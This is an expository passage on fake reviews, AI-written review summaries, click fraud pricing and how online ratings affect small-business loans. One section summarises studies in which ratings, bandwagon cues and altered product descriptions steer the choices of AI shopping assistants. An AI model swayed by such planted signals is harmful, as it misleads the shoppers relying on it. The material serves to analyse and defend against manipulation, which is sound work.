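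Apple filtered about 10 percent of these reviews, some for violations other than manipulation. The researchers identified the manipulated ones using the number and tone of the reviews, along with a large language model. They classified 86 percent of the filtered reviews, about 5 million, as manipulated.

When the number of manipulated five-star reviews for an app doubled, its ranking improved by 11.1 percent, or 82 places, within a week. The ranking improved even when manipulated one-star reviews doubled, by 9.2 percent, or 68 places. Both results imply a typical rank of about 740. The same percentages would move an app in 20th place by only about two places.

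Gu and colleagues attribute the second result to visibility. They found that fake praise closely resembled genuine praise, while fake complaints were worded more distinctively. Users may therefore recognise the complaints as fake and ignore them, but the extra one-star reviews a competitor pays for could still draw attention to the app.

The effects were weaker for paid apps and non-game apps, which fits the idea that people read reviews more critically when they have more to lose. The researchers' summary is inconsistent about developer size. The effects are weaker for unknown developers in one passage and for large, established developers in another.

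The text analysis shows that a computer can tell fake complaints from real ones, but not that users did. A simpler explanation is that if people have to download the app before posting fake reviews, their downloads may raise its ranking whatever they write. On Amazon, the reviewers' own purchases similarly count as sales.

Manipulated reviews raised rankings at first, but after about a month their effect turned negative as Apple found and removed them. This correction took up to six months. The evidence concerns proportional changes in the number of reviews, so it doesn't support the summary's claim that a single fake review distorts rankings for half a year.

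The reversal seems to conflict with the simulation by Adamopoulos, in which the distortion outlasts the fake feedback. The two systems may differ in how long they use old data. A chart of popular apps depends largely on recent downloads, so an app needs new downloads to stay on it, whereas a recommender may go on using purchases from years ago. The decline in the App Store does resemble the one that followed recruitment campaigns on Amazon.

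Developers who buy fake reviews may also buy advertising or fake downloads in the same week, and saboteurs may pick apps that are already rising. Either would link fake reviews to better rankings even if the reviews had no effect. The journal version of *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* uses instrumental variables to deal with this problem. This method relies on a variable that changes the number of fake reviews but doesn't otherwise affect the ranking. The results depend on that assumption, which the data can't fully confirm. The study also counts any fake reviews that Apple missed as genuine.

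### Two false ratings in a thin record

A false rating changes an item's average most when the item has few honest ratings, and its influence can grow when the average affects which items people look at next.

In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated this process with 50 items of known quality. Each item started with 0, 2, 5 or 10 honest reviews. A single attacker gave the worst item the highest possible rating and the best item the lowest. Ordinary users then arrived one at a time, chose an item and rated it honestly, with some random error.

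Most users in the simulation preferred items with high average ratings. A parameter called beta, set to 1.5, 2.5 or 4, controlled the strength of this preference. Rules of this kind usually make an item's chance of attracting the next user proportional to e raised to the power of beta times its average rating. Under such a rule, an item rated one star higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to attract the next user when beta is 1.5, and about 55 times as likely when beta is 4.

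The two false ratings did the most damage when items started with no reviews. The worst item rose many places, the best item fell, and the averages became less accurate overall. With two honest reviews per item, the damage was much smaller, and with five or ten, the averages lost almost no accuracy.

Fujisaki and Yang also report that two well-chosen ratings do more harm than an attack on many items at once. They argue that a broad attack reduces the differences between items, so popularity has smaller differences to amplify. They give no figures for this comparison, so it is less secure than the result about honest reviews.

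Some users in the simulation were *contrarians*, who preferred to rate items with low averages. The researchers call the protection these users provide "behavioral buffering." Most of the benefit came when the share of contrarians rose from zero to 10 percent, and increases beyond 30 percent added little. Contrarians were better at stopping the worst item from rising than at bringing the best item back up.

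The researchers argue that a false five-star rating makes a bad item popular and that later users reinforce that impression. This seems to conflict with their model, in which users rate honestly, so each new visitor to a bad item should pull its inflated average back down. By contrast, most users avoid a good item with a false one-star rating, so nobody corrects the error. Contrarians might help mainly by giving neglected items more honest ratings, which lets those items overtake the bad one. The researchers measured errors and ranks but not where users' attention went, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

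A shop could apply the main result by waiting for a minimum number of reviews before it promotes an item based on its rating. This would protect new products from a single attacker, but it wouldn't stop the typical review buyer on Amazon, who recruits more than one reviewer for a product that already has dozens of reviews.

### AI summaries of reviews

Since August 2023, Amazon has shown an AI-written summary above the reviews of many products. An average rating counts every star rating, but the summary draws more on some reviews than on others. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that this favours sellers who buy fake reviews.

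By their account, Amazon's software first looks for keywords that come up in many reviews, such as "battery life" or "easy to clean". It then classifies each mention as positive or negative and adds up the results. A small language model turns the keywords and their overall tone into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the keywords does not affect the summary.

People who write fake reviews often have little experience of the product, so they tend to praise its general merits. Genuine customers write about their own experiences, such as finding that a kettle doesn't fit under their tap. Sellers also ask fake reviewers for long reviews, which cover more subjects. Fake reviews are therefore more likely than genuine ones to mention a common theme.

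To test this, Zhai and Ching used older Amazon reviews that earlier research had linked to the trade in fake reviews. They counted a review as fake if it had five stars, was for a product whose seller had bought reviews, and came from a reviewer whom other researchers had identified as fake. They grouped the reviews by subject with a standard keyword-extraction technique.

| | Fake reviews | Genuine five-star reviews | All genuine reviews |
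|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 61 | 40 | 45 |
| Similarity to each other (1 = same meaning) | 0.203 | 0.189 | 0.174 |
| Share that mention a common theme | 50% | 44% | 42% |

The differences are consistent but modest. If 30 percent of a product's reviews are fake, these shares imply that about 34 percent of the reviews behind the summary are fake. The fake reviews were also more positive than genuine five-star reviews, which adds to their effect on the summary's tone.

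Amazon's own software may work differently, so the researchers also collected the keywords and summaries of 16,921 products in September 2025. They couldn't tell which products had fake reviews, so they relied on indirect signs. They used products that Amazon itself sells as a comparison group, because Amazon very rarely buys reviews. The suspicious group was products with low grades from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews.

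Amazon's keywords had 33 mentions per 100 reviews on products that Amazon sold and 45 on other sellers' products. Products with low RateBud grades had 74 mentions per 100 reviews, and all others had 40. The second comparison may be partly circular. RateBud's grades depend partly on the quality of the review text, so repetitive reviews could both lower a product's grade and produce more mentions of the same keywords.

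The summaries of suspicious products were also more positive. Zhai and Ching had the language model GPT-4.1 convert each summary into a star rating, and compared products that appeared on the same page of search results and had similar customer ratings. The summaries of Amazon's own products were rated about 0.07 stars lower than those of other products, and the summaries of suspicious products about 0.1 stars higher. Even a tenth of a star can separate a product from many of its competitors, because half of all the products had average ratings between 4.3 and 4.6.

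Fake reviews should be rarer for expensive products, because sellers refund the reviewers. Among products over $100, the difference between Amazon's products and other sellers' disappeared. This makes it more likely that fake reviews caused the difference, although cheap and expensive products also differ in other ways.

The researchers then looked at sales ranks from 2022 to 2024. After Amazon introduced the summaries, suspicious products moved up by about 20 percent relative to others, while products sold by Amazon moved down by about 10 percent. The groups' trends had not differed significantly before the launch.

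The sales result is the weakest part of the study. RateBud's grades date from 2025 and depend partly on how quickly a product gathered its reviews, so a product whose sales rose quickly in late 2023 could have received a low grade because of that growth. The products sold by Amazon don't have this problem, but Amazon chooses which products it sells, and its selection may have changed over the same period.

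Better software wouldn't necessarily help. Zhai and Ching point out that an algorithm better at finding common themes will pick up even more of the fake reviews. The software would need an estimate of which reviews are genuine before it counts them.

AI summaries can also mislead when every review is honest. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that language models changed the framing or sentiment of the original text in 26 percent of summaries. Shoppers who read only the summary cannot detect false reviews or these changes.

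### AI shopping assistants

An AI shopping assistant picks products for the shopper. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon, Google and OpenAI promoted new shopping tools before the 2025 holiday season. Amazon's Rufus answers questions about products, and Google's tool can complete a purchase. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* cites a consultancy's survey in which 37.7 percent of Americans who shop with AI said they use it to summarise reviews.

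Researchers test AI shopping assistants in simulated shops, where they can change one detail at a time. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) introduced a shop that randomly varies ratings, reviews, prices and positions, so that researchers can identify what caused a choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changes to ratings, prices, product order and persuasive messages produced large and predictable shifts in what AI agents chose. An agent that favours products with higher ratings will also favour products whose high ratings were bought, unless it can tell which ratings are genuine.

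Claims about popularity can mislead these systems too. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that shopping recommendations became less reliable when the researchers added signs of authority, marketing language or bandwagon cues. A bandwagon cue suggests that many people have chosen a product, which is the impression brushing creates.

The same study asked models to choose between academic papers. A prestigious affiliation lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro by as much as 32.5 percent, whereas changing the order of the options lowered it by one percentage point. Newer models may respond differently, and choosing a paper differs from choosing a product such as a kettle.

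Assistants may also change which kind of manipulation works best. Recommenders built on language models rely heavily on product descriptions, and *GuardAgent* (2026) notes that false user profiles are less effective against them. Manipulators turn to the descriptions instead. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that changing an item's description can promote or demote it. A description is a feature, not feedback, and a seller can rewrite it without refunding anyone. But if an assistant buys a product because of a misleading description, the shop records the purchase as a genuine sale, and the ranking learns from it.

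*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly written their own queries and sent them directly to a model, rather than testing the products that shoppers use. A shop's assistant might screen out suspicious reviews before the model reads them, or give the model sales figures that an outside test leaves out. The experiments so far show that ratings and popularity claims can affect what a model recommends, but they can't measure how often a fake review changes what a real shopping assistant recommends.

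## What do false clicks do to advertising systems?

The advertiser pays for a false click on a search advertisement, because search engines charge by the click, whereas a seller who wants a fake review has to pay for it. The search engine also uses the click to estimate the advertisement's click-through rate, and that estimate affects where the advertisement appears and what later clicks cost.

### Publishers and rivals

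*Click fraud* means clicking an advertisement without any interest in it, to profit at the advertiser's expense. *Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) describes two main motives: publishers click the advertisements on their own sites to earn more, and advertisers click a competitor's advertisements to exhaust its budget.

An advertiser gains from false clicks on a competitor's ad when they use up the competitor's daily budget. The ad then disappears for the rest of the day, and the advertiser moves up without bidding more. Wilbur and Zhu argue that raising the competitor's costs would not be worth the effort by itself, because it does not increase the advertiser's own profits.

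Publishers may commit click fraud more often than rivals do. In a 2006 survey by the trade magazine Advertising Age, which Wilbur and Zhu cite, 42 percent of search advertising agencies said they had been victims of click fraud. Asked about the type, 78 percent named clicks by publishers and 53 percent named clicks by rivals. The survey is old, and the agencies must have been guessing to some extent, since they can't tell from a click who made it or why.

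### The price of a false click

Suppose a search engine has room for one advertisement. Each advertiser bids the most it will pay for a click, and the search engine estimates the value of showing each advertisement by multiplying the bid by the estimated click-through rate. The runner-up bids $0.40 and has an estimated rate of 5 percent, so showing its advertisement is worth $0.02. The winner bids $3 and has an estimated rate of 2 percent, so showing its advertisement is worth $0.06.

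The winner pays only when somebody clicks. The price is the runner-up's value per showing divided by the winner's own estimated rate:

$0.02 ÷ 2% = $1.00 per click

At two clicks per hundred showings, the winner pays an average of $0.02 per showing, which is what the runner-up's advertisement was worth. Suppose someone then adds enough false clicks to double the rate to 4 percent, and later stops.

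| Stage | Actual click rate | Estimated rate | Price of a click | Payment per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fraud | 2% | 2% | $1.00 | $0.02 |
| The fraud starts | 4% | 2% | $1.00 | $0.04 |
| The estimate has caught up | 4% | 4% | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| The fraud stops | 2% | 4% | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| The estimate has caught up again | 2% | 2% | $1.00 | $0.02 |

When the fraud starts, the advertiser overpays by 2 cents per showing. Once the estimated click rate has risen to match the false clicks, the advertiser gets twice as many clicks at half the price, so the payment per showing returns to normal. When the fraud stops, the advertiser underpays by 1 cent per showing until the estimate falls again. The overpayment per showing is twice the underpayment, so the two cancel out only if the underpayment lasts twice as long.

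### Estimates based on clicks

How long each stage lasts depends on how the search engine estimates the click-through rate. *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates* (Immorlica, Jain and colleagues, 2005) compared several methods.

An obvious way to estimate the click rate is to take the share of the last 1,000 showings that drew a click. The estimate then takes 1,000 showings to adjust fully to a rise or fall in the rate. The overpayment shrinks as the estimate adjusts, but in the example it still adds up to about $7.73, while the later saving is only about $6.14. The advertiser loses the difference of $1.59 each time the fraud starts and stops.

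The search engine could instead count how many showings it took to get the last 20 clicks. At the true rate of 2 percent, 20 clicks also take 1,000 showings, so both methods normally use the same amount of data. During the fraud, 20 clicks arrive within 500 showings, and afterward the next 20 take 1,000, so the estimate rises quickly and falls slowly. The advertiser overpays by $5 in total and later saves $5.

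Immorlica and colleagues call a method of estimating an ad's click-through rate *click-based* if the weight it gives each past showing depends only on how many clicks have come since, not on how many showings or how much time has passed. The method divides the total weight of the showings that drew a click by the total weight of all showings. Older showings must also lose weight fast enough that they eventually stop affecting the estimate.

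The simplest click-based estimate shows why the losses and savings cancel. It is one divided by the number of showings since the last click. If a click comes on the 50th showing, the estimate is 1/50 and the click costs $0.02 × 50 = $1.00. If a fraudster clicks on the 20th showing, that click costs $0.40, and a genuine click on the 50th then costs $0.60. The total is still $1.00 because the advertiser pays 2 cents for each showing since the last click, however many clicks there are. An estimate based on a single gap is too noisy for practical use. Longer averages spread the charge for each showing over several later clicks, but that charge still totals at most 2 cents.

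The general result compares an advertiser's average payment per showing with and without fraud. A fraudster may add any fixed share of false showings and choose which of them to click. With a click-based estimate, fraud raises the expected average payment by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of showings grows. This holds even if the fraudster knows in advance which advertisements genuine users will click, and even if the true click rate changes over time, as long as that rate stays above some fixed positive value.

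No such limit applies to an estimate based on a fixed number of showings. To exploit it, the fraudster divides the showings into blocks as long as the estimation window, clicks on all the false showings in one block and on none in the next, and repeats this. The average payment per showing is then approximately

p × (1/2 + 1/α) × ln(1 + α)

where p is the runner-up's value per showing and α is the number of false clicks for each genuine one in the blocks with false clicks. When false clicks double the rate, α is 1 and the advertiser overpays by about 4 percent. If the true rate is 2 percent and a tenth of all showings are false, α is about 5.6 and the advertiser overpays by 28 percent. A similar attack works against an estimate based on a fixed period, such as the last hour.

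With a click-based estimate, the advertiser still pays 2 cents for every false showing, as it would if the search engine charged by the showing. But the fraudster has to work much harder to do the same damage than if the price per click didn't adjust. In an example from Immorlica and colleagues, a click costs $1 and the click-through rate is 1 percent. A million false clicks at that fixed price would cost an advertiser $1 million, but at one cent per showing, costing the advertiser that much would take 100 million false showings.

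### Budgets and other limits of the guarantee

The result assumes that one advertisement keeps winning and that the runner-up's value never changes. A competitor can break the first assumption with false showings that nobody clicks, which lower the winner's estimated click rate. In the example, the winner bids $3 and loses its place when that rate falls below about 0.67 percent. The guarantee limits what the winner pays, but it doesn't cover whether the search engine picks the best advertisement. Research on bandit algorithms with corrupted feedback studies that problem.

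False clicks can also exhaust an advertiser's daily budget early, so a rival can use them to take the slot even if the advertiser's average payment comes out right in the end. Suppose the winning advertiser has a daily budget of $40, enough for 2,000 showings at the normal 2 cents each. If false clicks double the click rate in the morning and the search engine estimates that rate from the last 20 clicks, the advertiser overpays by $5 while the estimate adjusts, and the budget runs out after about 1,750 showings. The advertiser recovers the $5 through cheaper clicks once the fraud stops, but by then the rival has had the slot for the rest of the day.

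Real search pages also have several places for advertisements. Wilbur and Zhu suspect that this encourages click fraud, because every lower bidder can move up when the top bidder's budget runs out. They didn't model it because it makes bidding strategies much harder to predict. Google also recalculates its ranking for each position, based on the advertisement's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to, among other factors. A false click therefore affects the price less directly than in the example, and the proof doesn't automatically apply.

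### False sign-ups and false credit for sales

Many advertisers care less about clicks than about *conversions*, such as purchases or sign-ups, and let software adjust their bids accordingly. Suppose an insurer is willing to pay $20 for each person who fills in a form asking for a quote. On one website, 100 clicks produce 5 genuine forms, so the software bids up to $1 per click. On another, 100 clicks produce 2 genuine forms and 8 that a program filled in with invented names. The software counts all 10 and bids up to $2 per click. At those prices, the insurer pays $20 for each genuine form on the first website and $100 on the second.

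In the earlier example, false clicks eventually made each click cheaper. False sign-ups have the opposite effect here because they raise the software's estimate of what the clicks are worth. The loss can continue until the insurer reports the false forms to the software. Purchases are harder to fake because somebody has to pay for the goods.

Sharma (2026), a Google vice president, reports in *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* that Google reduced advertisers' exposure to invalid leads, the industry's term for false enquiries, by an average of 30 percent in 2026. Sharma doesn't give the starting level or the counting method, so the figure doesn't show how common false leads are.

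Charging for purchases instead of clicks would remove the reward for clicks that don't lead to a purchase, but the advertiser could then hide some of its sales. According to Immorlica and colleagues, the same mathematics can remove the benefit of hiding them. If an advertiser reports only half of its purchases, its estimated purchase rate halves and the price per purchase doubles, so it saves nothing in the long run. Google took a more direct approach when it tested charging for actions in 2007, requiring advertisers to use its own tracking software, as Wilbur and Zhu note.

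Some websites falsely claim credit for genuine purchases. Many shops pay commission to websites that send them customers. When a visitor follows a link from one of these websites to the shop, the browser stores a *cookie*, a small file that identifies the website, and the website earns commission if the visitor buys something within a set period. In *cookie stuffing*, a website plants the cookie without the visitor following the link. If the visitor later buys something from the shop, the website collects commission on a sale it did nothing to bring about.

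The shop immediately loses the commission, and its sales records also become misleading. They show that the website's visitors buy a lot, so software that learns from them will spend more on that website and less on advertising that does attract customers. Checking the purchases won't reveal the problem, because they are genuine. The shop would have to stop working with the website and see whether sales fall.

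### Do search engines gain from click fraud?

Search engines earn money from every false click they fail to catch. In 2006, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested that the problem would correct itself because advertisers would pay less for bad clicks. He called this "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen." Google soon published a blog post, "Let Click Fraud Happen? Um, No," that rejected this approach.

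The model by Wilbur and Zhu partly supports Schmidt. Two advertisers compete for one ad slot, and the winner pays the loser's bid for each click. Suppose the loser would pay $1 for each of 100 genuine clicks. If both advertisers know that publishers will add 25 false clicks, a fifth of all clicks will be worthless, so both cut their bids by a fifth. The winner pays 80 cents for each of 125 clicks, and the search engine still earns $100.

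If two advertisers don't know how many false clicks to expect, the outcome depends on how similarly they value the ad slot. When they value it about equally, the winner makes little profit and sets a tight budget in case there is a lot of fraud, so the search engine earns less than it would without fraud.

When the place is worth much more to the winner than to the loser, as with searches for the winner's own brand name, the winner sets no budget and pays for every click. The price it pays is the loser's bid, which is relatively high because the loser would have set a budget and stopped paying if there had been too many false clicks. The winner lacks that protection, so the search engine earns more than it would without fraud.

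Uncertainty about how many false clicks publishers will make also gives rivals a reason to click. If the winning advertiser knows the number, it can set a budget too large for a rival to exhaust, and the rival won't try. If it doesn't know, a rival may try to exhaust a small budget, but with a large one the advertiser could pay for more of the publishers' false clicks.

Wilbur and Zhu also find that a search engine can gain from fraud that everyone expects if it ranks advertisements by bid times number of clicks. But in their auction, the winner pays the loser's bid for each click. The search engine in the earlier pricing example adjusts the price for both advertisements' click-through rates, so the finding doesn't apply directly to auctions of that kind.

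In their published article, Wilbur and Zhu conclude that a search engine can sometimes profit from letting some false clicks through. Like the finding that a review platform can lose money by quietly deleting fake reviews, this result concerns incentives and isn't evidence of what any company does. The model includes only one search engine and doesn't account for advertisers who leave because they no longer trust it.

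Wilbur and Zhu recommend that a neutral auditor check search engines' fraud detection, since a company that explained its filters to advertisers would also reveal them to fraudsters. They also recommend paying publishers a share of advertising revenue instead of a fixed amount per click. False clicks lower advertisers' bids, so a publisher paid a share would bear some of the cost. This deterrent is weak if the advertisements appear on many websites, because one publisher's clicks then hardly change the bids.

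### How much traffic is invalid?

*Invalid traffic* is broader than click fraud. It includes showings of ads as well as clicks, and it covers accidents and harmless bots, which are programs that visit websites automatically. The Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure advertising, distinguishes general invalid traffic, which routine checks such as lists of known bots can identify, from sophisticated invalid traffic, which takes further analysis to identify. Rates of invalid traffic are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of traffic and were measured at the same stage of filtering.

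Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Ad Networks Misbehave*, studied advertisements that fill the screen when a phone app opens. Some of these open the advertiser's page when the user shakes the phone. The researchers found advertising networks whose software was so sensitive that walking could set it off. In one popular app, the page could open while the phone lay still on a table. The networks counted these events as genuine responses and billed advertisers for them.

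To measure how common this was, the researchers ran 31,823 apps from four Chinese app stores on simulated phones. They reopened each app every five minutes for 24 hours and simulated movements too gentle to count as a deliberate shake under a Chinese standard. Depending on the store, between 1.70 and 4.96 percent of apps opened an advertiser's page without a deliberate response, some after a shake too slight to be intentional and others after a stray tap or swipe. Experts examined 100 of these apps and traced the behaviour every time to the advertising network's code rather than the app developer's. The false clicks benefit the network, which also counts them, rather than a publisher or a rival.

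These are shares of apps, not of clicks, and one popular app could produce more false clicks than hundreds of obscure ones. The study also reports that one network refunded a large advertiser 4 million yuan (about $600,000), or 18 percent of what the advertiser had paid it during the period. But the advertiser had started investigating because its figures looked wrong, so 18 percent is probably not typical.

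*Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (2025) reports a seven-day live test of software that turns down suspicious opportunities to show an advertisement. Clicks fell by 3.78 percent, but the number of users who converted fell by only 0.72 percent, which suggests that most of the lost clicks had little value. The click fraud rate fell by 3.59 percent in relative terms, so a rate of 10 percent, for example, would have fallen to about 9.6 percent. The test results don't include the actual rate.

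In *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* (2025), Adalytics, which analyses advertising data for advertisers, looked for advertisements in the records of three web crawlers, bots that visit pages for purposes such as research and security. These crawlers weren't trying to defraud anyone, and some openly identified themselves as bots, but Adalytics found that advertising companies had shown them advertisements from thousands of brands over at least five years. A tool from the verification company Integral Ad Science labelled the declared bots as human 17 percent of the time and the undeclared ones 77 percent of the time.

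Adalytics doesn't estimate how much advertising goes to bots overall. It says that some advertisers' invoices included advertisements shown to bots, but this doesn't mean that advertisers paid for all of them. According to AdExchanger's *Adalytics*, Google replied that it often identifies bots before it sends the bill and sometimes shows them advertisements on purpose, so that fraudsters don't realise they've been detected. DoubleVerify, another verification company, called the findings inaccurate and misleading in its *Response to Adalytics’ March 28 GIVT Report*. Correct billing would protect advertisers' money, but advertising companies would also have to keep advertisements shown to bots out of the data they use to estimate click-through rates.

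Companies that sell protection against invalid traffic publish many of the other figures, and they benefit when the problem looks large. *Education brands bidding on rival names face 9.3% invalid clicks, Lunio finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports one such company's claim that invalid traffic in education advertising rose from 4.08 percent in late 2025 to 5.42 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The 9.3 percent in the title is the rate for advertisements shown when people search for a competitor's name. That higher rate could come from rivals clicking each other's advertisements, but it doesn't show who clicked.

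Estimates of false clicks can depend more on which campaigns are measured than on anything else. PPC Land reports that DoubleVerify found fraud rates of 0.5 to 0.9 percent in North America, depending on the device. DoubleVerify also found that AI bots made 15 percent of the clicks in campaigns without protection, though it notes that not all of these bots are fraudulent.

Estimates of money lost can be weaker still. Mawson (2026), *SA advertisers lose up to R12bn a year to ad fraud*, reports an analytics company's estimate that South African advertisers lose between 2.8 and 12 billion rand a year. The company found that 20 to 60 percent of spending was wasted in the campaigns it analysed, and applied those percentages to an estimated national market of 14 to 20 billion rand for automatically traded advertising. Its co-founder said he couldn't claim that the campaigns were representative,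 so the national total is little more than a guess.

Google says that language models helped it cut invalid traffic from deceptive or disruptive advertising practices by 40 percent, but again does not give the original level. In November 2026, it began showing advertisers how much money its filters had saved them and how much it had credited to them later, according to Sharma. Advertisers can see from these amounts how much invalid traffic Google caught in their own campaigns, but not how much it missed.

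## Do online ratings and sales records affect who gets a loan?

Fake reviews and fake sales can mislead a lender as well as the platform that records them. A bank often struggles to assess a loan to a small shop or restaurant, because such businesses publish few figures and own few assets that the bank could sell after a default. Online ratings are free to look up and give some idea of whether customers will keep coming.

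### Half a star on Yelp

Well-rated businesses might get better loans even if no lender looked at a review, since a capable owner is likely to please both customers and banks. In *The Financial Consequences of Online Review Aggregators*, Huang (2025) used Yelp's rounding to isolate the effect of the rating itself. Yelp averaged a business's reviews but displayed the result to the nearest half star, so an average of 3.74 appeared as 3.5 stars and 3.75 as 4 stars. Businesses just below and just above a rounding point should be alike in almost everything except their displayed stars, so if their loans differ sharply, the stars are the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

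Huang matched businesses on Yelp with loans backed by the US Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports bank lending to small firms that can't get credit on reasonable terms. An earlier draft, *The Financial Consequences of Customer Satisfaction* (Huang 2019), covers about 16,000 loans from 2004 to 2016. The average loan was $372,000 over ten years. The average *spread*, the interest rate minus banks' benchmark prime rate, was 2.9 percentage points. On average, borrowers pledged collateral, assets the lender can take after a default, worth 34 percent of the loan.

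In the published version, half a star more lowered the spread by 25 basis points, or 0.25 percentage points, and collateral requirements by 6 percent. On a loan of $200,000, the lower rate saves the borrower about

0.0025 × $200,000 = $500

in the first year, and less in later years as the debt shrinks. Average collateral on such a loan would be about $68,000, and 6 percent of that is roughly $4,000. If the figure instead means 6 percent of the loan, the reduction is $12,000. The article's abstract is ambiguous on this point.

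The draft reported a larger effect on interest rates, 36 basis points, and a 40 percent increase in the chance of getting an SBA loan for an extra half star. But the SBA released data only on approved loans, so Huang had to compare borrowers with all the other businesses on Yelp, most of which had probably never applied. Better-rated businesses may simply apply more often. The baseline chance was also only about 3 in 10,000 in any month.

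Two other results in the draft are reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. If each extra half star lowers the spread by 36 basis points, a full extra star should lower it by 72, but across the whole sample a full extra star went with a spread only 4.5 basis points lower. Something else about highly rated businesses would have to raise their spreads by almost as much as the stars lower them, and the draft doesn't identify it. The draft also found that an extra half star cut the chance of default by 2.6 percentage points, but only 1.25 percent of all the loans defaulted, so businesses just below a rounding point would have to default at least twice as often as the average borrower.

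Huang repeated the analysis at false rounding points, where the displayed rating doesn't change, and found no significant jumps. This suggests that the displayed stars have some effect, though its size is uncertain.

### Do lenders read the stars?

A loan officer might look up an applicant on Yelp, or see the same rounded rating in Google's search results. But the rating could also affect a loan without any lender seeing it, by bringing in customers whose spending shows up in the business's accounts. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (Luca 2016) used the same rounding points and found that one more star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent, an effect confined to independent restaurants. At that rate, half a star would add roughly $25,000 to $45,000 a year to the revenue of an independent restaurant with $1 million in sales, enough for a lender to notice.

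Huang's draft tests whether online star ratings matter more when a lender knows less about the borrower. The table shows how many basis points an extra half star took off the loan spread.

| Comparison | Lender probably knows less | Lender probably knows more |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between borrower and lender | 61 (far) | 23 (near) |
| Competitors near the borrower | 40 (few) | 32 (many) |
| Borrower's history with the SBA | 20 (first loan) | 12 (second loan) |

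The difference by distance is by far the largest and most reliable. Extra customers alone don't easily explain it, because customers come to a restaurant whether its bank is near or far. A more plausible explanation is that distant lenders look at ratings because they can't visit. But distant lenders might also rely more on sales figures, which the extra customers improve, and Huang had no record of what loan officers looked at.

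Customers did respond to the stars. Huang used new reviews as a proxy for customers, and found that businesses just above a rounding threshold were slightly more likely to receive more reviews the next month than in the current one. The difference was only 0.1 percentage points overall, but about half a percentage point at the boundaries between 3.5 and 4 stars and between 4 and 4.5. So both explanations are probably partly true.

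A fake review can improve a seller's loan offer as soon as it raises the displayed rating, provided the lender considers ratings. If the lender responds only to sales, the review must first attract real customers. The lender then sees genuine revenue, but that revenue may disappear once those customers are disappointed.

### Fake reviews at a rounding point

Yelp rounded average ratings to the nearest half star, so a business with 40 reviews and an average of 3.725 displayed 3.5 stars. One fake five-star review would raise the average to 3.756 and the display to 4 stars. Owners could see how Yelp rounded, so some may have posted fake reviews before applying for a loan.

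If many did, the businesses on either side of the rounding point would no longer be alike. The group just above it would contain more owners who plan ahead, or who badly need money. Careful planners might have received cheaper loans anyway, which would make the stars' effect on loans look larger than it is. Owners in financial trouble would make it look smaller.

Manipulation of this kind should leave unusually many averages just above the rounding points and few just below. Huang sorted the averages into narrow bins and found no significant excess in the bins just above. But this test could easily miss a moderate excess. Even with the wider of the draft's two bin sizes, a bin just above a rounding point could hold about 70 percent more averages than a typical bin and still be within the usual margin of error.

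Fake reviews can be common without invalidating the comparison. An owner who buys ten reviews to look better, without aiming for a particular average, may end up on either side of a rounding point. The method fails only if many owners can and do target a precise average. The test therefore shows only that there was no obvious bunching of Yelp ratings just above the rounding points, not that the ratings were genuine.

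### Restaurant debt in Paris

*Online Reputation and Debt Capacity* (Derrien, Garel and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,474 independent restaurants in Paris between 2007 and 2017. TripAdvisor, a review site, rounded their ratings to the nearest half point. Restaurants just above a rounding point had more debt than those just below it. The difference was 2.66 percent of total assets, or about €23,000 for the average restaurant, which had assets of €880,000.

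This estimate covers restaurants within 0.1 points of a rounding threshold. When the researchers narrowed the range to between 0.04 and 0.08 points, the estimate fell to between 1.2 and 1.4 percent of assets and was no longer statistically significant. The result was stronger and more consistent among restaurants that had stayed on the same side of a threshold for the last six months of the year. Among these restaurants, a rating half a point higher was associated with additional debt equal to 8.7 percent of assets.

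Buying a few reviews just before visiting the bank would therefore probably not help a restaurant owner get a loan. If restaurants' review-buying campaigns are as short as most of those on Amazon, few would keep a rating up for six months. A temporary rise that does bring a loan could still have lasting consequences, because Parisian restaurants borrowed more after gaining half a point but did not significantly reduce their debt after losing it.

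Derrien and colleagues suggest that banks care about rounded ratings because customers do, even though banks have time to work out the exact average. Someone choosing a restaurant on a phone sees the rounded rating first and can filter the results by it. The rounded rating therefore affects the restaurant's future income, and a sensible bank will take it into account.

The amount of debt on a restaurant's balance sheet depends on how much the owner wants to borrow as well as how much the bank will lend. The extra half point raised bank debt by 1.84 percent of assets, which was statistically significant. Other debt, which came mostly from shareholders, family and friends, rose by 0.80 percent of assets, which was not. The researchers take this difference as a sign that banks became more willing to lend, since friends and family already know the business. But the estimates are too imprecise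 to establish that the two kinds of debt responded differently.

Jean-Philippe Weisskopf, one of the researchers, adds in Hospitality Net's *How customer ratings can help secure a loan for your restaurant* that bankers confirmed in informal conversations that they use ratings before granting loans. This is anecdotal, but it is the most direct evidence that lenders themselves look at ratings.

Weisskopf also argues that fake reviews are less of a problem for loan officers than for diners, because loan officers have more time to examine each case. To test whether lenders discount suspicious ratings, Derrien and colleagues looked at reviews by people who had written at most one other review on TripAdvisor. These made up 12 percent of all reviews and were about 0.2 points more favourable than the restaurant's average. Among restaurants whose ratings these reviews hardly affected, a rating half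 a point higher was associated with extra debt equal to 5.28 percent of assets, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.40 percent among restaurants whose ratings they affected more.

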